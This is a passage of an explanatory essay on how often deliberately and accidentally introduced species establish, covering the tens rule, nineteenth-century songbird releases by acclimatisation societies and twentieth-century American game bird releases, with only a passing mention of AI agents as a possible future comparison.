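# Deliberate and accidental species introductions: how often each establishes, and what this suggests about AI agents

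## What counts as established, and where the tens rule comes from

An introduced species is one that people have carried outside its native range and that lives in the wild there or was released into it. People have moved songbirds, game birds, fish, garden plants and pest-eating insects on purpose, and many other organisms by accident, including weed seeds in grain, insects in cargo and animals aboard ships. Some introduced species soon die out. Others become established (botanists say "naturalised"), meaning they maintain a wild population by reproducing, without further releases or care. An established species that spreads widely from where it was introduced is invasive, though some authors keep that word for species that also do harm.

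Invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies species introductions. According to its tens rule, about one species in ten passes each step on the way from import to pest, so about one introduced species in ten establishes. The figure is useful in practice because the case for border controls depends on how many arrivals would go on to cause trouble. In their chapter on the rule in Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology* (2018), Jeschke and Pyšek note that biologists have also applied it to genetically modified organisms. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or other software, are a newer candidate for the rule because companies deploy them on purpose and in very large numbers. Past introductions might serve as a reference class for them, meaning a set of past cases used to make a starting estimate for a new one. But one in ten may be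 the wrong estimate for things that people release deliberately, repeatedly and with care.

### Four stages, three steps

The British ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out the stages in 1996. An imported species is in the country but contained, in a garden, a cage or a fish farm. It is introduced once it is found in the wild, whether it got out or somebody released it. It is established once it has a self-sustaining wild population, and a pest once it has a negative economic effect. The three steps between these stages are escaping, establishing and becoming a pest.

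Most of the cases that are hard to classify fall between introduced and established. A garden plant whose seedlings come up along a roadside for a summer or two and then vanish is introduced but not established, and botanists call it casual. A population that people keep adding to is harder to classify. Ecologists use the term propagule pressure, or introduction effort, for how many individuals people release and on how many occasions (a propagule is anything that can start a new population, such as a seed, a spore or an animal). Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, calls the number in a single release propagule size and the number of releases propagule number, and distinguishes both from the seeds or young that the species produces after arrival. High propagule pressure helps a small population survive chance losses early on. It can also make a species look common in a place where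 it never established, because it could not maintain itself there without new releases. Pearson points out that such a species disappears once the releases stop.

### A thousand imports

Suppose that people import 1,000 species. If one in ten passes each step, 100 get into the wild, 10 of those establish, and one of the 10 becomes a pest. Williamson allowed the rate at each step to be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the difference compounds over three steps. At 5%, the 1,000 imports yield 50 species in the wild, two or three established ones and probably no pests. At 20%, they yield 200, 40 and 8. The expected number of pests is 64 times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom, so exceptions to the rule should be rare.

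An animal that people release on purpose skips the first step, escape into the wild. It counts as introduced on the day of its release, and under the rule its chance of establishing is one in ten. A garden plant must escape first, which under the rule also has a one in ten chance, so its chance of establishing, counted from import, is one in a hundred. Anyone who divides established species by releases for animals and by imports for plants will find a tenfold advantage for the animals even if the rule holds perfectly for both.

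Authors do not always keep these claims apart. In *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe*, Jeschke (2011) starts the count at introduction, so that of 100 introduced species, about 10 establish and 1 becomes invasive. Pearson starts with species that arrive, a tenth of which survive as casuals. In *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) apply the rule only to the last step, from established to invasive. The end point has also changed from "pest" to "invasive", although a plant can spread across a country without doing much harm and a parasite can do damage as soon as it arrives. Jeschke and Pyšek therefore split the rule into one version about invasion and another about harm.

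### Where one in ten came from

The rule goes back to an analysis of British invasions that Williamson published with K. C. Brown in 1986. Ten years later, Williamson and Fitter compared it with the early databases of introduced plants and animals and found that it fitted a range of British groups. The plant evidence was thin, drawn from what Pfadenhauer and Bradley describe as small groups of species in Great Britain and Australia. Jeschke and Pyšek write that no model or argument supported the 10% figure, which was "simply picked" on the idea that most foreign species fail. That is a fair criticism of the rule's theoretical basis, but the figure could still describe the data well.

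Williamson and Fitter knew that the tens rule did not describe all of the data. Their exceptions included British crop plants, the birds of Hawaii, mammals on islands, and insects released for biological control of pests and weeds. A US National Academies report gives figures for insects, which it credits to Williamson and Fitter. About 10% of all introduced insect species establish, compared with about 33% of those that people carefully selected and released as control agents. The Academies used the second figure to show how hard establishment is even with expert help, but it also shows a threefold advantage for deliberate release. People also introduce crop plants deliberately and tend them, so the rule's listed exceptions already leaned towards deliberate introductions.

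### Routes of introduction

Philip Hulme and colleagues drew up the standard classification of introduction routes in 2008, with six classes. *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy* (Hulme, Bacher and colleagues, 2017) restates them.

| Route | How the organism gets in | Example | Deliberate or accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | People set it free in the wild on purpose | Insects let loose against a weed | Deliberate |
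| Escape | People import it to keep, and it gets out | Muskrats from a farm near Prague, 1905 | Deliberate |
| Contaminant | It travels unnoticed in or on traded goods | Red imported fire ants in soil with farm shipments to the United States, 1930s | Accidental |
| Stowaway | It rides on a ship, vehicle, container or traveller, with no link to the goods | Zebra mussels in ballast water discharged into the Great Lakes, 1980s | Accidental |
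| Corridor | It spreads along infrastructure that joins two regions | Fish swimming through a canal | Neither |
| Unaided | It spreads by itself from a region where it is already foreign | A bird flying in from a country where people had released it | Neither |

Whether escapes count as deliberate introductions is debatable. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* recounts how five muskrats escaped near Prague and the species overran the European continent within three decades. Nobody wanted that, but somebody had chosen the species, shipped it alive and kept it fed, which might make deliberate introductions more likely to establish. Escapes therefore belong with releases, with the caveat that an escaped species has the extra step of getting out of captivity.

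The comparison excludes the last two routes because nobody carries the organism over the border. Gilroy and colleagues argued in 2016 that species that arrive by these routes should count as native. Hulme and colleagues called the proposal unworkable and unwise, because the species would not have arrived without an earlier introduction or a man-made channel.

The routes can be sorted by mechanism as well as by intention. Essl and colleagues (2015) describe three mechanisms: import of a commodity, arrival of a transport vehicle, and natural spread. Accidental and deliberate introductions can share a mechanism. A contaminant arrives by accident, but it comes with a commodity, and people may treat it the same way they treat the commodity. For example, a weed seed in a sack of seed corn ends up in the same ploughed field as the corn.

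The scheme has grown since 2008. Canavan, Avery and colleagues report in *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, a 2026 preprint, that the six classes now have 44 subcategories and that the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, has proposed this version as a global standard. In 2024 Faulkner and colleagues widened the scheme again, to ten dispersal mechanisms, including natural movement. Canavan and colleagues think the schemes still lack a consistent distinction between primary pathways, which take a species across a border into a new region, and secondary pathways, which then move it around within that region.

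This matters when labelling a species "deliberate" or "accidental". Americans imported Asian carp in the 1970s for fish farming and to clear water weeds. The carp escaped, then moved up the Mississippi system during floods, and anglers who mistook the young for native baitfish tipped them out of bait buckets. The import was deliberate, but much of the later spread was not. For establishment rates, it makes sense to label a species by its first crossing, but later movements give it more chances to establish, and Canavan and colleagues warn that these movements are much less well documented. Even the first crossing can be hard to classify. They list lantana and Japanese knotweed, both brought in as ornamental plants, under release, though escape would fit at least as well. The plants count as deliberate introductions either way, but the choice determines whether escaping is counted as a step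 they had to pass.

### Testing the rule

In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) studied all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent to find which had been introduced to the other, established there and spread. Introduction was the most selective step, with only about 5% of the native species introduced in either direction. About 50% of the introduced species established, and about 50% of the established species spread. Out of 100 introduced vertebrates, about 50 would therefore establish and 25 would spread, whereas the tens rule predicts 10 and 1. The 25 and the 1 are not strictly comparable, because Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, while Williamson and Fitter counted pests. Success did not clearly differ between the two directions, which is evidence against the old idea that European species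 are exceptionally good invaders.

The figure for birds worldwide is similar. In the global data set that *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites, 744 of 1,466 introductions failed, so 49% succeeded. But this data set counts introduction events, whereas Jeschke and Strayer counted species. A species that fails nine times and settles on the tenth attempt counts as one success in one species, but one success in ten events. Repeated release can therefore raise the rate per species even when no single release has become more likely to work.

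Later reviews included other groups of species, since vertebrates might have been a special case. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, collected 74 published tests of the rule. They counted a test as supporting the rule if the rate fell within Williamson's range of 5% to 20%, as undecided if it was below 5% or between 20% and 25%, and as evidence against the rule if it was above 25%. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule. It fitted plants and invertebrates better than vertebrates, but no more than half of the tests on either group supported it.

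Jeschke and Pyšek then enlarged the collection to 102 tests from 65 publications and estimated the rates themselves. On average, more than 40% of introduced species established and more than 30% of established species spread. For the step from transport to introduction they had too few studies to say much. Pooling all the steps, they found large differences between groups:

| Group | Average share passing a step | Number of tests |
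|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 51% | 34 |
| Plants | 24% | 21 |
| Invertebrates | 23% | 8 |

The 24% for plants is a pooled average across escape, establishment and spread, so it is not an establishment rate, and the invertebrate figure is based on only eight tests. Jeschke and Pyšek nonetheless propose dropping the tens rule and using 50% for vertebrates and 25% for everything else. The tens rule was even less accurate on harm. It predicted that one in 100 introduced species would have a significant harmful impact, but about 16 in 100 did. For a later and larger test of the last step in plants, Pfadenhauer and Bradley assembled a global database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species, or roughly three invasive species for every ten established ones.

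The researchers who proposed the new rules admit that they share some of the old one's faults. The new rules also have no theory behind them, and any such percentage depends on the period and area studied. If researchers scored a set of species in the 1990s and score the same set again today, the rate will usually have risen, because people have kept introducing them. The rate also tends to be higher in a large region than in a small one, because a species that people have taken several times to both Liechtenstein and the United States is likelier to find somewhere suitable in the United States.

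The gap between 50% and 10% remains, but its cause is unclear. Fish, birds and mammals are the animals that people have most often stocked, hunted, farmed and kept, so the high rate for vertebrates could be due to deliberate introduction rather than to the kind of animal they are. But *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2006) found that although people were much more likely to introduce game species than species nobody hunted, the game species tended to be less likely to establish. Failed introductions also often go unrecorded, so the recorded rate may be too high.

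## Birds released by acclimatisation societies, 1850–1900

Songbirds are a good group in which to look for an effect of deliberate release. In the second half of the nineteenth century, acclimatisation societies, which imported and released foreign animals and plants, moved dozens of songbird species around the world. They chose the species, paid for the birds, looked after them and often tried again when a release failed. They also recorded many of their failures, so we can calculate a success rate.

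### What the societies wanted

The French naturalist Isidore Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire founded the first acclimatisation society in Paris in 1854, and similar societies soon followed in Britain and its colonies. The London society aimed to bring colonial animals to England, while the society in Victoria wanted to bring animals from England and other colonies to Australia, according to Underoverarch's *The acclimatisation affair*, an article on a New Zealand blog. The society in Canterbury, New Zealand, modelled itself on both in 1864.

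Settlers in New Zealand missed British birdsong and had an insect problem. Te Ara, the New Zealand government's encyclopedia, describes trains stopping in the 1860s because crushed armyworm caterpillars had made the rails greasy. Native birds ate insects, but they foraged on farmland only if there was bush nearby, and the settlers were clearing the bush.

Some societies had explicit criteria for choosing birds. A species had to eat insects in summer but manage on fruit, seed or grain in winter, stay all year, and breed fast enough to reduce insect numbers. Someone choosing species that were likely to establish might use much the same criteria. Convenience also favoured such species, because buyers preferred birds that ships' captains could get cheaply and that would probably survive the voyage. Settlers released only 37 of Britain's 214 breeding species in New Zealand, and most of these were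 common, widespread birds that live in Britain all year (Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey, 2006, *Factors Affecting the Release, Establishment and Spread of Introduced Birds*). Some of the societies' success may therefore come from their choice of species rather than from anything they did for the birds afterwards.

Some of the introduced birds stripped grain and damaged fruit, and within 15 years of their arrival New Zealanders were shooting them, laying poisoned grain and paying bounties for their eggs and heads.

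### Buying, shipping and releasing the birds

The societies advertised in English newspapers for live birds and hired specialists to collect them. The best known was Richard Bills, a bird fancier from Brighton. *Acclimatisation*, an 1868 newspaper item on Papers Past, describes a visit to his two large store-rooms, where the birds were kept in travelling cages of two to twenty. Transport was often cheap or free because many committee members had links with shipping agents, according to Te Ara. The cages travelled on deck, and the societies counted a voyage from England as a success if more than a quarter of the animals survived.

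Moulton and Cropper (2014), in *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, describe a 94-day voyage to New Zealand that 166 of 444 birds survived. Of 150 larks shipped to Australia in July 1860, seven survived.

For *Lasting the distance* (2020), Pipek, Blackburn and colleagues searched the societies' papers and digitised newspapers for more cases. They found 122 ships that carried songbirds from Europe to New Zealand between 1850 and 1885, and could calculate the birds' survival rate for 37. The median was 28%, and rates ranged from zero on the *Berar* in 1865 to 78% on the *Tintern Abbey* in 1875.

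Pipek and colleagues found no sign that longer voyages killed more birds, as they had expected, among voyages of 90 to 139 days. The season of departure and a species' size and diet made no clear difference either. The odds of survival rose by about 12% annually, as large organised shipments replaced haphazard private ones. Survival was also significantly better when Bills or his son Henry travelled with the birds than on other ships in the same years. The quality of care therefore seems to have mattered, at least at sea. The Canterbury society evidently valued it. NZETC's *Exotic Intruders* relates that the society sent Bills straight back to England for more birds after he landed with a consignment in February 1872.

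Keepers put larger birds, such as blackbirds and thrushes, in individual cages for the voyage and sometimes cut their wing feathers. Birds with cut feathers had to stay in an aviary after landing until the feathers grew back. Some birds survived the voyage but were never released. In 1880 the *Waimate* reached Canterbury with a different set of species from the one the society there had ordered, and the society refused some of the birds, including 107 bramblings, a kind of finch. Pipek and colleagues think this refusal may be why New Zealand has no bramblings today.

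Another mix-up may have had the opposite result. According to a 1924 newspaper story held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Canterbury society ordered twelve dozen hedge sparrows but received house sparrows, five of which were alive on arrival. The story may be embellished, but if it is true, the society brought in one of the country's most prolific birds by mistake, in a shipment it had planned and paid for.

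The early societies often released more birds when a release failed, and could stop importing once one worked. By 1877 New Zealanders were catching blackbirds, starlings and skylarks locally by the hundred, and Pipek et al. (2015) found no record of shipments of these species from England after 1876. Many of the later "introductions" were therefore birds hatched in New Zealand, which had not endured a sea voyage and came from populations already doing well there.

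### The same birds in three countries

Moulton and Cropper compared releases of passerines, or perching birds, at nine sites, each with an acclimatisation society or something similar. Four were in New Zealand (Auckland, Wellington, Canterbury and Otago), two in Australia (Victoria and the Adelaide area), and three in the United States (New York, Cincinnati and Portland, Oregon). They limited the comparison to 1850–1900 so that the ships and landscapes would be roughly comparable.

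Each species counts as one release per site, however many birds the society let go there and however many times it tried. This gives 170 releases of 50 species. Sixty-nine of the releases (41%) succeeded, and 17 of the species (34%) succeeded at one or more sites.

Moulton and Cropper list the outcome of every release but do not add up the successes by country, so the figures below are counted from their list.

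| | New Zealand | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 48 of 96 (50%) | 18 of 34 (53%) | 3 of 40 (8%) |
| Releases of European species | 44 of 71 (62%) | 15 of 27 (56%) | 3 of 38 (8%) |
| Releases of the 13 species tried in all three countries | 33 of 44 (75%) | 14 of 23 (61%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Species that established at one or more sites | 14 of 41 (34%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

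About half of the societies' releases established in two of the countries, but fewer than one in ten did in the United States, although the societies had much the same aims. Deliberate release by enthusiasts therefore does not guarantee a high rate. The American rate is close to what the tens rule predicts, and the other two are about five times as high.

The Americans do not appear to have chosen worse birds, since almost all the species they released were European. European species did better overall, succeeding in 62 of 136 releases (46%), compared with 7 of 34 (21%) for species from elsewhere. Some of those other species had only a short way to travel, from Australia to New Zealand. The Australian magpie established at all four New Zealand sites, but the other seven Australian species failed there in all 13 releases.

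The 13 species released in all three countries give the fairest comparison. House sparrows and starlings established in all three, while robins, linnets, siskins and bullfinches failed everywhere. The countries differed only in the other seven species. Skylarks, goldfinches, greenfinches, blackbirds and song thrushes established in both New Zealand and Australia, and chaffinches and yellowhammers established only in New Zealand. All seven failed at every American site where they were released.

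The three American successes were house sparrows in New York and Cincinnati and starlings in New York. This count slightly overstates the societies' success, because house sparrows had appeared in Cincinnati by 1869, before the society there began its work in the early 1870s. House sparrows were also introduced unusually often. *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* counts about 135 introductions or transfers within North America, out of more than 250 worldwide.

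When Moulton and Cropper compared the three countries using one success rate per site, the difference fell just short of statistical significance for all species combined (p = 0.06). It was significant for European species (p = 0.04) and for the 13 shared species (p = 0.03). This evidence is limited, as expected with only nine sites. Tests that treated every release as a separate trial gave much smaller p-values (0.0006 or below).

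The problem with those tests is that the releases were not independent trials. Species released at several sites in one country either succeeded at all of them or failed at all of them, except for the rook in New Zealand and the starling in the United States, which had mixed results. In New Zealand this is partly because societies restocked from each other's successful populations. If Otago released skylarks caught from an existing New Zealand population, their success was little further evidence that skylarks could live in the country.

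Counting each species once per country, as in the last row of the table, avoids the problem. New Zealand's rate then drops from 50% to 34%, because the birds that did well there went to more sites (3.5 on average) than the birds that failed (1.7). The lower figure agrees better with other counts. Duncan and colleagues found that 34 of 120 bird species released in New Zealand had established, or 28%, in a list that also includes ducks and game birds. Te Ara lists 41 of 130 as established, or 32%, though a few of its 130 species only ever lived in captivity. A third is probably a better estimate for New Zealand than a half, but it is still more than three times the American rate, which hardly changes when each species is counted once.

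Skylarks released in Brooklyn when it was still mostly farmland lived there until the city grew over their habitat. Moulton and Cropper score this as a failure, although they also mention the Brooklyn skylarks alongside introduced populations that seemed established and then crashed. Counting them as a success would give the American sites 4 successes out of 40 instead of 3. The count also covers only three cities, so it omits the tree sparrows that established after a release in St Louis in 1870.

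### Why the American releases failed

Moulton and Cropper considered several explanations and could not settle on one. They note that New Zealand received the most species and ended up with the most established ones. This explains a larger number of successes but not a higher percentage. They also doubt that the number of birds in each release accounts for the pattern, though Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reject their wider case against release size.

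The birds may have reached America in poor condition, though the journey is unlikely to have been the cause. A ship from England could reach New York in as little as 12 days in the 1850s, and in 1870 the train from there to San Francisco took a week. Birds bound for New Zealand spent three months or more at sea, so if travel time had determined the results, New Zealand's should have been the worst. But nobody knows how long the birds sent to America were caged before their release, or how well their keepers treated them.

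Comparing species also makes the birds' condition look less important. House sparrows and robins both died in exceptionally high numbers on the way to New Zealand. The sparrows that survived gave rise to a population that spread across the country, while robins travelled on 29 ships and never established. (A rumour that the shippers sent only male robins goes back to a single doubtful source.)

The Americans may also have been bad at releasing birds. This explanation is somewhat plausible, since the Billses made a measurable difference to survival at sea. But Moulton and Cropper had no information about the American releasers' skill, and they thought it unlikely that so many incompetent releasers would all be in one country. Portland's releases began more than a decade after Cincinnati's and on the other side of the continent, so people in both places would have had to mishandle the same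 species.

The remaining possibility is that the American sites were harder for these birds to settle in. Moulton and Cropper suggest a harsher physical environment, competition from native species, predators, or a mixture of these. Climate is a reasonable guess for New York and Cincinnati, which have colder winters than southern Australia or most of lowland New Zealand. It is a weaker explanation for Portland, where winters are mild and wet, rather like England's, and where all 16 releases failed. One of those releases was of 35 pairs of starlings, a species that later spread across the country.

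Studies covering more places than New Zealand have not found that competition from native birds generally stops introduced birds from establishing. In New Zealand, though, a lack of competition may have helped. According to Te Ara, most of the successes there were on land that settlers had cleared for farming, which resembled the British countryside and which most native birds could not use. European farmland birds may therefore have had few competitors.

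### Birds worldwide

*Determinants of establishment success in introduced birds* (Blackburn and Duncan, 2001) is the largest of the older studies. The 49% success rate mentioned earlier for birds worldwide comes from its data and is close to the rates for releases in New Zealand and Australia. Blackburn and Duncan wanted to know why islands and temperate countries have so many introduced birds. The traditional answer was that mainlands and the tropics have more native species, which keep newcomers out.

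Raw success rates cannot show whether islands are easier to colonise than mainlands, or low latitudes harder than high ones, because people sent different birds to different places and sent the same species to many of them. Blackburn and Duncan therefore used a statistical model that gave each species, each larger group of related species and each region its own baseline rate. After allowing for these differences, they found that islands were no easier to colonise than mainlands and low latitudes were no harder than high ones. They concluded that islands and temperate countries have more introduced birds probably because people released more birds there.

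Success was more likely when birds were released close to their home latitude, when they were released within their native region of the world, and when their species had a large natural range. Closely related species did not reliably have the same outcome. Blackburn and Duncan concluded that success depends on the combination of species and place, and the seven songbirds that thrived in New Zealand but failed in America illustrate this. Latitude alone does not explain those seven, because New York and Portland are both nearer to Britain's latitude than Melbourne and Adelaide are.

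Regions still differed after all these adjustments. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2005) report in *Causes of exotic bird establishment across oceanic islands* that, in Blackburn and Duncan's model, the regions with low success included North America and South-east Asia, and those with high success included sub-Saharan Africa and tropical America. This makes it less likely that Moulton and Cropper happened to pick three cities with unusually low success, although both data sets probably include some of the same releases.

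New Zealand was not an especially easy place for birds to establish either. According to Cassey and colleagues, 56% of bird releases succeeded in Hawaii and 35% in New Zealand, although the average number of birds released per species was similar. Across 41 oceanic islands and archipelagos, they found that releases succeeded more often when they were larger, and less often where people had also introduced many kinds of predatory mammals, such as rats and pigs. The number of native bird species made no clear difference, which is further evidence against the competition theory. Predators could in principle explain the American failures, since the mainland had many native ones, but the study covered only islands.

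*The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) describes a much larger dataset of 27,723 records covering 971 bird species, collected from books, articles, websites and correspondence with local experts. The dataset includes failed introductions as well as successful ones, but leaves out single escaped birds. There are many more records than introductions, because each record is one species in one place according to one reference, and several references can describe the same introduction.

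*Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* (Redding and colleagues, 2019) analysed 4,346 introduction events and found that location mattered most. Moulton and Cropper had leaned towards the same conclusion, using nine sites and a much simpler method. However, the two studies cover somewhat different kinds of introduction. *The Global Distribution and Drivers of Alien Bird Species Richness* (Dyer, Cassey and colleagues, 2017) found that half of all known bird introductions date from after 1956. Many of those came through the trade in cage birds, so a worldwide sample includes many birds that no society chose, cared for on a voyage or wanted in the wild.

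If location matters this much, an average success rate depends heavily on where the birds were released. Moulton and Cropper's overall rate of 41% combines 8% at the three American sites with 51% at the other six.

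## Game birds released for shooting

The acclimatisation societies could release only the songbirds that survived the voyage. But American state game departments in the twentieth century bred foreign pheasants, partridges and quail on game farms and released them by the thousand, often for years. Most of these birds still failed to establish, so effort alone is not enough to establish a species.

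The earlier record was poor too. The Wilson Ornithological Society's *Some Thoughts Concerning the Introduction of Exotic Game Birds*, from 1956, counts three successes among the many foreign game birds that Americans had tried to introduce since about 1790: the ring-necked pheasant, the Hungarian (or grey) partridge and the chukar, a partridge from Asia.

### The Foreign Game Investigation Program

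The US government set up this programme in 1948 under the biologist Gardiner Bump. State biologists first identified land short of game, and federal biologists then studied birds living in similar habitats and climates abroad. By 1968 they had recommended 26 species or subspecies for trial and dropped more than 150 others, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service press release *"Foreign Game Investigation" Booklet Issued by Sport Fisheries and Wildlife* (1968). Eight kinds of bird showed promise at that point.

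The programme ended in 1970. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (Moulton and Cropper, 2019) reports that 13 of 17 game bird species failed everywhere they were released in the continental United States, although 10 of the 13 had established elsewhere in the world. Four of 17 is a 24% success rate, higher than the tens rule predicts but only about half the usual rate for vertebrates. One of the four, the chukar, was already established in four states by 1954, so its success was not entirely due to the programme.

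Virginia kept unusually full records. Taylor's *Foreign Game Bird Stockings and Results in Virginia* compiles reports on 159 releases the state made between 1958 and 1969, totalling 37,388 birds. Some figures for Nevada come from *A Critique Concerning Foreign Game Bird Introductions* (1965) by Gullion, a critic of the programme.

| Bird | State | Number released | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Iranian pheasant crossed with Chinese ringneck | Virginia | 13,983 | Apparently established in two areas |
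| Japanese green pheasant | Virginia | 5,476 | Still breeding near the coast after eight years |
| Eastern Iranian pheasant crossed with Chinese ringneck | Virginia | 3,822 | Apparently established in one area |
| Black francolin (a partridge-like bird) | Virginia | 2,008 | Gone within four years |
| Kalij pheasant | Virginia | 1,228 | Gone within four years |
| Red-legged partridge | Virginia | 220 | Gone within four years |
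| Grey francolin | Nevada | 2,300 | Apparently gone by 1965 |
| Common sandgrouse | Nevada | 2,000 | Apparently gone by 1965 |
| Black francolin | Nevada | 600 | Apparently gone by 1965 |

In 1969 Virginia's biologists reported birds still present from 108 of the 159 releases, or 68%. But 45 of those releases were less than two years old, and only 32 had lasted more than five years. The state had also added more birds to many of them, which made the results hard to interpret. Taylor describes a private release of pheasants on Cedar Island in 1947 that people considered a success for years, although the birds persisted only because they were restocked almost every year. *Introduction Of Exotic Game Birds In South Carolina* reports that Western Iranian pheasants likewise survived only in areas where the state released more every year.

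In *Summary of Foreign Game Bird Liberations, 1969-78*, Banks (1981) collected records from 23 states that kept releasing birds around and after the programme's end, and found "regrettably little follow-up" on the releases.

Virginia's biologists also reported predatory mammals at 85% of the Japanese green pheasant releases and poaching at 80%, yet 90% of those releases still had birds. They reported each hazard at only 20% of the kalij pheasant releases, but those birds vanished. Predation therefore does not seem to explain which species failed, although biologists may have noticed more of it where birds survived. Climate ruled out some species. Reeves's pheasants could not tolerate Virginia's weather even on the game farm, and red junglefowl there got infected feet after frost cracked the skin.

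### Chukars and ring-necked pheasants

The chukar is a good test of whether release effort affects establishment because the same species was released in many places, mostly by professional wildlife staff. Moulton et al. (2015), in *Inconsistencies among secondary sources of Chukar Partridge (Alectoris chukar) introductions*, used two surveys of state agencies by Christensen, a Nevada biologist. By 1970 the agencies had reported releasing 793,424 chukars in 40 states. Ten of those states, all in the West, now have self-sustaining populations.

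| State | Released by 1954 | Released by 1970 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 6,399 | 13,655 | Established by 1954 |
| Washington | 7,041 | 50,920 | Established by 1954 |
| Idaho | 8,581 | 25,710 | Established by 1954 |
| California | 44,554 | 55,000 | Established by 1954 |
| Montana | 3,629 | 7,854 | Uncertain in 1954, established later |
| Nebraska | 14,750 | 28,142 | Failed |
| Wisconsin | 43,013 | 43,013 | Failed |
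| Minnesota | 85,000 | 85,000 | Failed |

Minnesota released 13 times as many chukars as Nevada had by 1954, but failed to establish a population. The 1970 totals overstate the importance of the number of birds released, because the four states with established populations released another 78,710 after 1954. Washington then released more than 51,000 between 1970 and 1978. The releases continued because hunters wanted more birds to shoot, whether or not the species needed help.

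Gullion thought habitat and climate explained the pattern. Chukars thrived on dry western slopes where snow melted quickly and they could reach the seeds of cheatgrass, their staple food. Even within Nevada, they failed in many places that differed only slightly from those where they succeeded. In Minnesota in 1965, a few survived on mine dumps near Ely, where people fed them. Moulton et al. agree that the site mattered most, and note that the states where chukars succeeded are drier and more mountainous than those where they failed.

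The success rate for chukars depends on whether one counts states or release records. By state, it is 25% (10 of 40). Moulton et al. also matched 38 chukar records in a widely used 2012 data set to individual states, and 18 of those (47%) are successes. Eight of the successes are separate releases in California. Fourteen of the failures are small releases that appear to be from Utah, where the chukar is now established and the state agency reported releasing 185,911 birds.

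The ring-necked pheasant needed far fewer birds to establish. Taylor dates the first recorded American success to 1881, when O. N. Denny sent 100 pairs from Shanghai to Oregon's Willamette Valley. Many other states copied Oregon, but pheasants established in only 19 states, all northern or western. Gullion notes that settlers had already planted the valley with the kind of grain that pheasants live among in the Old World, much as farmers in New Zealand had made fields that suited British songbirds. Pheasants did poorly in cotton country and on rangeland away from crops.

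In the programme's records, larger releases of chukars and Himalayan snowcocks succeeded more often in the states where those species could live. Gullion's conclusion that thousands more birds will do no better if one or two hundred healthy ones fail is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it fits the complete failures and similar cases abroad well. New Zealanders released some 28,000 grey partridges in a national effort between 1959 and 1970. The species had succeeded in North America, but BirdLife Australia's *Failed introductions of Galliformes* lists the New Zealand effort among the failures.

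Gullion also thought the programme had put birds in the wrong places. Bump had planned to fill land that native game birds did not fully occupy. Nevada instead released most of its francolins and sandgrouse in farm valleys that already had the state's densest populations of Gambel's quail, a native bird that ate the same food.

### The coturnix quail

States released fewer coturnix, or Japanese quail, than chukars, but did so within a few years and without the federal programme. In 1955 Missouri obtained 70 pairs from a Californian importer and soon supplied breeding stock to other states. The birds could lay fertile eggs at five weeks old, so a game farm could produce thousands in a season. In the progress report *Coturnix or Japanese Quail Investigations in the United States*, the Missouri biologist Stanford (1957) complained that many states had joined in because doing so was popular.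 Some of the exaggerated claims about the bird had come from wildlife professionals. Stanford warned that any failure would be "a colossal one".

Stanford counted at least 23,000 birds released in 1956 and more than 207,000 in 1957. Wetherbee and Jacobs (1961), in *Migration of the Common Coturnix in North America*, give a lower total of 171,865 in 14 states up to May 1958, including 61,277 in Oklahoma, but had no figures for at least three other states. The states planned to release about 127,000 more that year. If they did, the total was probably about 300,000 or more.

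None of these releases is known to have established a population. The most detailed account, Stephens's *Coturnix Quail Investigations in Kentucky*, covers 24,147 birds released over three years. Staff searched the release areas, sometimes with dogs, and found ten nests and 28 broods, so the birds could breed in the wild. But observers saw only two coturnix in a spring following a release, and by the end of the study none were known to live in the state. In Arkansas, most groups disappeared within one or two weeks (James 1972, *Failure to Establish Feral Coturnix Quail Populations in Arkansas*).

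Migration is the most popular explanation. Coturnix migrate in their native range, and many of the birds released in America flew south in autumn. Few seem to have come back. A migratory population cannot last unless enough birds return to the same area to find mates. Wetherbee and Jacobs studied 143 recovered banded birds, most of them shot, and 60% had travelled more than 100 miles. However, they included only birds found over 100 miles away or at least 60 days after release, which excludes birds shot nearby soon after release. Of Stanford's 197 band recoveries from the 1956 releases, 148 were from the release areas. The true share of long-distance travellers was therefore probably well below 60%, though birds that left were harder to find.

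Biologists disagreed about how much predators mattered. Stephens attributed about 30% of 1,466 known deaths in Kentucky to predators, but did not think they were the main reason for the failure. James found signs of predation on only 3% of the Arkansas birds and concluded that most had left. Wetherbee and Jacobs thought that most birds released in early spring died of predation, starvation or exposure because there was not yet enough cover. They believed the season of release mattered far more than the number of birds. They found mid-July best in Nebraska, but the Arkansas birds stayed longest after a November release, up to 100 days at one site.

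Captive rearing probably reduced the birds' chances. The Kentucky birds went straight from heated brooder houses to open fields, and Stephens believed that most of the early deaths occurred within 24 hours. The adults were rejects from the breeding flock, some of them injured or blind in one eye. Tens of thousands of such birds were released, but each received little care. Still, rearing cannot explain all the failures. Gullion notes that New Mexico's more than 7,600 chukars failed completely, although they were reared and handled in much the same way as Nevada's. In Virginia, wild-caught black francolins from India lasted about two years, little better than farmed ones.

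### Pheasants in Britain

Pheasants are common in the British countryside, where shooting estates release tens of millions of them every year. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, puts the number released in the United Kingdom at 39 to 57 million a year. *Post-release distribution of pheasants in Scotland* (Davidson, 2025) cites a newer estimate by Sage and colleagues of 35 to 46 million a year over the past three years. Large-scale releasing grew rapidly in the 1960s, when wild pheasants could no longer meet the demand for shooting.

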